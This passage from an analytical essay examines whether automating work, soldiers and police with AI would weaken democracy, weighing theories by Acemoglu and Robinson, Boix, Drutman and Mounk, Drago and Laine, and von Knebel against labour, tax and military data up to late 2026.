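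Much would then depend on how many people were owners. If most adults held shares, directly or through pension funds, they would have an income and something the state wanted to tax. If a few people owned nearly everything, the government could support the rest only by taxing those few. By Dunning's argument, the rich would then have more reason to oppose democracy than they had in Venezuela, where oil paid for public spending that they might otherwise have been taxed to fund.

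## What the theories predict if machines replace workers and soldiers

Since 2016 several writers have argued that an elite with no need for workers or soldiers would have little reason to share power with them. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk made an early version of this argument in "When the Robots Rise," published in *The National Interest*. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that elites compare what they would lose by tolerating democracy with what they would lose by suppressing it. They argue that automation will make the rich lose more under democracy and less through repression.

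In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) is less pessimistic about rich countries. He considers partial automation, in which machines do all but highly skilled work, and full automation, in which they do all work. When he wrote, he thought partial automation was more likely.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of online essays. They argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that got its revenue from AI would no longer need people's money, and machines might also protect it from public anger.

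Other writers describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over what they used to do, without any sudden seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues. It notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Von Knebel's literature review in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to connect these forecasts with research on how democracy arose. He concludes that the automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger.

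### The argument in six premises

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Elites extended the vote largely because they needed people's taxes, work or military service, or because they feared revolt. (Gaining the vote)
2. The same needs and fears now stop elites from taking the vote back. (Keeping the vote)
3. Machines will do most or all paid work, so governments and firms will lose little if people refuse to work. (Both)
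4. Machines will also do most of the work of soldiers and police, so governments will be able to fight wars and suppress revolts without many people's cooperation. (Both)
5. Most income will go to the owners of machines. Voters will have more reason to tax the rich, who will have more reason to oppose democracy. (Both)
6. Nothing else, such as parties, courts or competition between countries, will protect the vote. (Keeping the vote)

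By itself, the argument predicts only that people in autocracies will find it harder to win political rights. To predict that existing voters will lose theirs, we must also assume that voters have kept the vote because elites depended on them or feared them. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Black southerners lost the vote even though landowners still relied on their work. Young men kept it after conscription ended, but armies still needed some of them.

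Von Knebel also points out that democracy has been rare in history, and that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. The long record of autocracy is weaker evidence about an automated economy than it seems, because most earlier states lived off farming. Their history is a guide only if automation removes whatever made industrial societies different, which is the point in dispute.

The table gives the predictions for each source of influence.

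| Source of influence | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Governments depend more on owners and highly skilled workers | Governments depend on owners alone |
| Work | Most workers lose bargaining power; people with scarce skills may gain it | Nobody can win concessions by striking |
| Military service | Little change while armies need many people | No bargaining power, if machines also replace the police |
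| Threat of revolution | Unclear: more inequality, but better surveillance | Unclear, but weaker if the government controls the machines |
| Party competition | Little change while elections work | Little change while elections work, but fewer people could stop a government from ending them |

### Taxes and work

Unrest is expensive for the rich today because, as Drutman and Mounk point out, they need managers, secretaries and cleaners to come to work. As machines take over these jobs, even a general strike would cost the rich less. The few people who maintained the machines could still do great damage by striking, as oil workers did in Iran. But they would probably be well paid and might have little reason to strike on behalf of the unemployed.

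Partial automation doesn't have to weaken workers. In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, von Knebel (2025) concedes that some earlier technologies made workers more productive and so increased their bargaining power. Whether AI does the same depends on how easily employers can replace the people who use it. An experienced engineer who can do the work of five with software is expensive to lose, but if the software lets anyone do her job after a week's training, she has less bargaining power even though she is more productive. Neither case arises under full automation, because there are no jobs left.

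Employers would also have less reason to support public spending. For most of the twentieth century, spending on mass education and health care helped both businesses, which wanted healthy, educated workers, and voters, who wanted better jobs. Boix expects AI firms that hire only a small part of the workforce to resist paying for these services. Voters without good jobs might stop asking for training and demand money instead.

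Drago and Laine go further and expect governments to cut public services severely. They argue that even if parents always want human teachers, this gives nobody a financial reason to fund schools. In a democracy, however, parents can vote for politicians who will fund them. Drago and Laine list voting among the reasons governments care about people, but give it little weight in their forecast. Their stronger point is that countries compete, so a government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people might fall behind one that did not.

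The theories also suggest that a growing share of revenue from taxes on AI companies would be a sign that governments are becoming less dependent on their people. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would have less financial reason to care whether people had jobs.

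Boix and von Knebel disagree about whether the owners of AI could move their wealth out of reach of taxes. Boix thinks they could, because digital know-how is useful anywhere, and expects owners to fear democracy less as a result. Von Knebel thinks AI could resemble oil, with wealth tied to computing power and private data, so that owners would have more to fear from voters. This probably depends on the asset, since software is much easier to move abroad than a data centre or the power station that supplies it.

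Neither outcome is clearly good for voters. In the worked example of the revolution model, suppose owners could avoid any tax above 5 percent instead of 30 percent. Democracy would then cost each rich person 0.1 per period instead of 0.6, but each poor person would gain only 0.025 instead of 0.15. The rich might leave voting rights in place because voters could no longer tax them much.

### Soldiers and police

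Military theories predict that ordinary people will have less bargaining power only if armies stop needing many people. A country that could defend itself with a few thousand technicians and drone operators could pay them well instead of extending voting rights. If defense were fully automated, the country would not need those workers either.

For people who already have the vote, the police matter at least as much as the army. A government that wants to cancel an election has to control its own cities, and it may fail if the people it sends refuse to use force. Drutman and Mounk think machines would solve this problem for the elite. Drones don't have to be persuaded, and the few remaining human guards would be unlikely to change sides because they would have well-paid jobs in a country with little other work.

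A smaller force is not always more obedient. If a hundred people can direct an army of machines, a plot to seize power needs far fewer members than it does today. Von Knebel suggests that automated forces would make coups less likely, but this is plausible only if the ruler alone controls them. If engineers in a company or ministry can switch the weapons off, the ruler depends on them, which would limit the ruler's power without giving any to the public.

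Cheap weapons could also give some power back to people outside the government. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine describe an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made of it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. The history of firearms fits this reasoning badly, so the price of weapons is at best part of the explanation.

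Von Knebel considers a modern version of this idea. Some analysts expect autonomous weapons to become widely available outside governments within about two decades. Elites might then have to appease the public again, but many groups would also be able to get dangerous weapons.

Drones probably would not help people win or keep the vote. A weapon that a dozen people can use gives a dozen extremists as much power to threaten the state as it gives a mass movement. Extending the vote can satisfy a large class of people who want a say in government, but it does much less to satisfy a few extremists. A government threatened by such small groups might prefer more surveillance to more democracy.

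### Whether people could still threaten revolt

The revolution model makes no clear prediction, because automation would change several of its conditions. More inequality would make revolt more attractive. In the worked example, poor people own half the average amount of capital, including their skills. If automation made their skills worthless and left them with a tenth of the average, they would gain from a revolt even if as little as 8 percent of the country's capital survived it, compared with 40 percent before. Democracy would also cost each rich person about 1.1 a period instead of 0.6, assuming average wealth stayed the same.

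Surveillance could make revolt harder. Boix explains that dictators usually know little about what people think, because their subjects have good reason to pretend to be loyal. With better information, a government can arrest a few organisers instead of attacking crowds, which takes fewer resources and is less likely to provoke further protest. By 2017 China had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn features of passers-by into data, and it was testing software to recognise individual voices on phone calls. Opposition groups can organise online too, but Boix reports that researchers have found little evidence that digital technology has helped them democratise autocracies.

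The effect on people without the vote would depend on how reliable surveillance was. If it prevented every revolt, the elite would never have to concede anything. If it occasionally failed, perhaps after a lost war or a cyberattack, people would have a rare chance to revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite is most likely to have to extend the vote when such chances are rare.

How much existing voters can tax the rich depends on how much the elite would lose by overthrowing democracy. Part of that loss is production lost to strikes and disorder, which would shrink if machines kept working. In the worked example, if a coup would cost each rich person 4.0, voters must keep the tax at or below 20 percent to avoid one. If the cost fell to 2.0, the limit would fall to 10 percent. People might therefore keep the vote but gain less and less from it.

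Drago and Laine accept that some autocracies, such as Oman, have built welfare states in response to threats of revolt. They doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people in an automated economy, because of the commitment problem and because AI would help governments detect threats early. They conclude that people will probably share in the wealth AI creates only if their country is already a democracy.

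### Von Knebel's doubts about fear of revolt

Von Knebel gives fear of being overthrown a much smaller role, arguing that it was probably not the main reason for modern democracy. He concentrates on transitions that leaders started or assisted and leaves out revolutions, partly because peaceful transitions have been more common and have lasted longer.

His main evidence is that countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. For example, Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 still needed help from NATO aircraft.

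Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolution. In Petrograd in 1917, the weapons that mattered belonged to soldiers who changed sides, not to private citizens. Aidt and Jensen's study of revolutions abroad and Aidt and Franck's study of the Swing riots both have weaknesses, but they are more relevant than a comparison of gun ownership and give the theory more support.

Fear of revolution could still have led to some of the transitions von Knebel studies, even though he leaves out revolutions themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about leaders who reformed to avoid a revolution, so it covers many of these peaceful transitions. Von Knebel cites their account of Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as one reason for concentrating on transitions led from above.

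His forecast is also hard to reconcile with his account of history. One of the two routes to dictatorship he considers most likely involves revolts becoming easier to prevent and suppress. This would endanger democracy only if fear of revolt, or the difficulty of suppressing one, now restrains elites.

Von Knebel is more confident about military service than the evidence allows. He cites Onorato and colleagues to support the claim that leaders could raise large armies more easily if they extended political rights at the same time. But several great powers, including Prussia and Japan, had universal conscription for decades before nearly all men could vote.

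The forecast depends on why elites extended the vote, because employment and repression may not change together. If fear of revolt was an important reason, a country with plenty of jobs could still become less democratic because its government had learned to prevent protest. If elites extended the vote mainly because they needed workers, better surveillance would matter less as long as people had jobs.

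### Whether elections would correct the problem

Theories based on party competition predict little change as long as elections work. People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and if there are many of them, some party will want their support. Boix relies on this when he argues that rich democracies would probably survive. Politicians who fear losing office have reason to respond to voters' problems, for instance with more education or limits on automation. A successful response would reduce conflict before it endangered democracy.

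Like Przeworski and Limongi, Boix finds that rich democracies rarely fail. Of the 69 collapses he counts between 1800 and 2007, half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and none were in countries above $10,000. He recognises that income may matter only because rich countries were also fairly equal, but replies that extreme poverty, once a major cause of revolutions and coups, has almost disappeared from these countries. More than nine in ten people in Europe and North America now have an income that would have put them in the top 5 percent there in the early nineteenth century. But without jobs, most of them would depend on the political system for the income that is supposed to stabilise it.

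Elections can correct the problem only if politicians answer to ordinary voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions did in the 1980s, and four times as much by 2012. Boix warns that the owners of AI could use such influence to block redistribution and new competitors.

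Voters may also want something other than redistribution. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews research finding that workers exposed to automation have often turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which don't support more generous welfare. This has happened even in countries that compensate people who lose out. Its survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India suggests one reason. Only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits, and a fifth would keep it even if they were offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

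People who valued their job for its purpose, company or status also became more pessimistic about politics if they expected AI to harm their industry. Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how people vote, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Even so, his findings are a problem for Boix's argument, because an election could replace the government without leading to policies that give displaced workers an income or a new source of bargaining power.

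Strong institutions might protect democracy even if elections produce poor policies. A forum post by Sophia and Arslan, who describe themselves as non-experts, summarises research based on V-Dem's data. That research finds that democracy is more durable where people take part in voluntary organisations, officials must obey the law, and parties have stable organisations with roots in society. But these protections may depend partly on work, because trade unions are among the largest voluntary organisations and many parties grew out of unions.

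Von Knebel argues instead that democracies last because they have outperformed autocracies. He cites a 2019 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country democratizes. He adds that democracies make better use of information and have usually won their wars, partly because they are more careful about which wars they fight. A country that became an autocracy would give up these advantages.

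He expects AI to reduce all of them, especially the advantage in using information. Soviet planners could not process enough data to run an economy from the centre, but a government with advanced AI might be able to. This is plausible for data collected by machines, such as electricity use or traffic, but less so where officials are afraid to report bad news, because a system trained on their reports would reproduce their mistakes and lies.

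### Why poorer countries may be in more danger

Boix expects automation to do more political damage in poorer countries. Several of them industrialised by offering foreign companies cheap labour. If robots can do the same work, companies have less reason to manufacture there and may move production closer to their customers in rich countries. Middle-income countries could then lose jobs and export markets, while the poorest might never industrialise.

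Their governments would also have less money to support people who lost their jobs. Boix therefore expects weak democracies to become more fragile and autocracies to become less likely to democratise. In an autocracy, elections can't force the government to respond, and the rulers themselves may not suffer from job losses.

The outcome depends partly on the price of machines. If automated equipment became as cheap as mobile phones, poor countries could make more goods for themselves. That would raise their average income, but under full automation the owners of the equipment would still receive nearly all the earnings.

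### Taxing or owning the machines in time

*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to fears of rule by the owners of AI by arguing that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the money it makes, perhaps with a focus on those who lose their jobs. People in democracies can do these things today. The disagreement is about whether voters would act before their bargaining power fell, and whether later governments would keep the protections voters had won.

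Drutman and Mounk thought in 2016 that little time was left to act. As inequality grows, the rich have more to lose from redistribution and more money to spend on preventing it. They considered the United States especially badly placed because of its campaign finance, its distrust of government and the many ways a minority can block political change. But they also noted that governments had abandoned old principles in earlier crises, such as the Great Depression. Ten years later, most working-age Americans still have jobs, so any deadline is later than they implied.

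Ownership may last longer than cash benefits. Boix suggests "universal basic capital" instead of a basic income. Each person would receive some capital at birth and, from adulthood, could spend only the returns on it. A tax on robots could pay for it. He thinks the scheme would encourage people to manage their money actively, and he worries that a basic income would discourage work and schooling and anger voters with permanent jobs.

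Such a scheme could also do part of what land reform did in South Korea and Taiwan, by giving people something the government would have to take back openly. If machines earned 80 percent of national income and the public owned a quarter of them, the public would receive 20 percent of national income. But shares are easier to seize than farms. A farmer lives on his land and can resist eviction, whereas people who only receive investment returns rely on a trustee or a computer record. A future government could freeze the payments or change the rules for everyone at once.

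By Weingast's reasoning, cutting a payment that every citizen receives equally might still provoke more resistance than cutting welfare, because it would obviously harm everyone. A fund that made such payments would therefore be safer than one that paid only people who had lost their jobs.

### Work and armies in late 2026

Most of the changes these theories predict had not yet happened by late 2026, although some measures were moving in that direction. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has fallen for decades. In the United States it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). This decline came before the recent spread of AI, and economists have offered several other explanations for it, including weaker unions.

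Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would reduce that share but raise average pay, because the economy would produce more in total. The calculation assumes competitive markets, so it may not hold if a few companies control AI. If the estimate is right, the political effects could offset each other. Employers would depend less on labour, but better-paid workers would have less reason to revolt or demand high taxes.

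The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). These figures don't measure how many workers the firms could do without.

The clearest sign of harm is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They do not find that AI has displaced workers on a large scale. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff. If so, the first to lose bargaining power would be people who already had little, and a strike by existing workers would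 still be costly.

Taxes on personal income and payrolls also raise about half of government revenue in the average OECD country, several times as much as corporate taxes. OECD governments therefore still have a strong financial reason to want people in work.

Both armies in the war in Ukraine use drones heavily but still need soldiers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Yet Ukraine was so short of infantry in 2024 that it lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. Russia called up about 300,000 men in 2022 and has since relied heavily on volunteers attracted by large payments. It has not offered them more political rights. This is consistent with Ticchi and Vindigni's model, which would predict that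 an elite able to motivate its soldiers with money does not extend their rights.

Other European governments are looking for more soldiers. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015 and Latvia in 2024, and Croatia's parliament voted in 2025 to restore compulsory training. Denmark extended conscription to women that year. Since January 2026, Germany has required 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about military service, and parliament can introduce compulsory service if too few people volunteer.

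These countries seem to expect drones to supplement their soldiers, not replace most of them. Their conscripts already have the vote, so the new laws can't show whether military service would help people win it. Policing has changed even less. Cameras and software can help a government find protesters, but human officers still have to arrest them.
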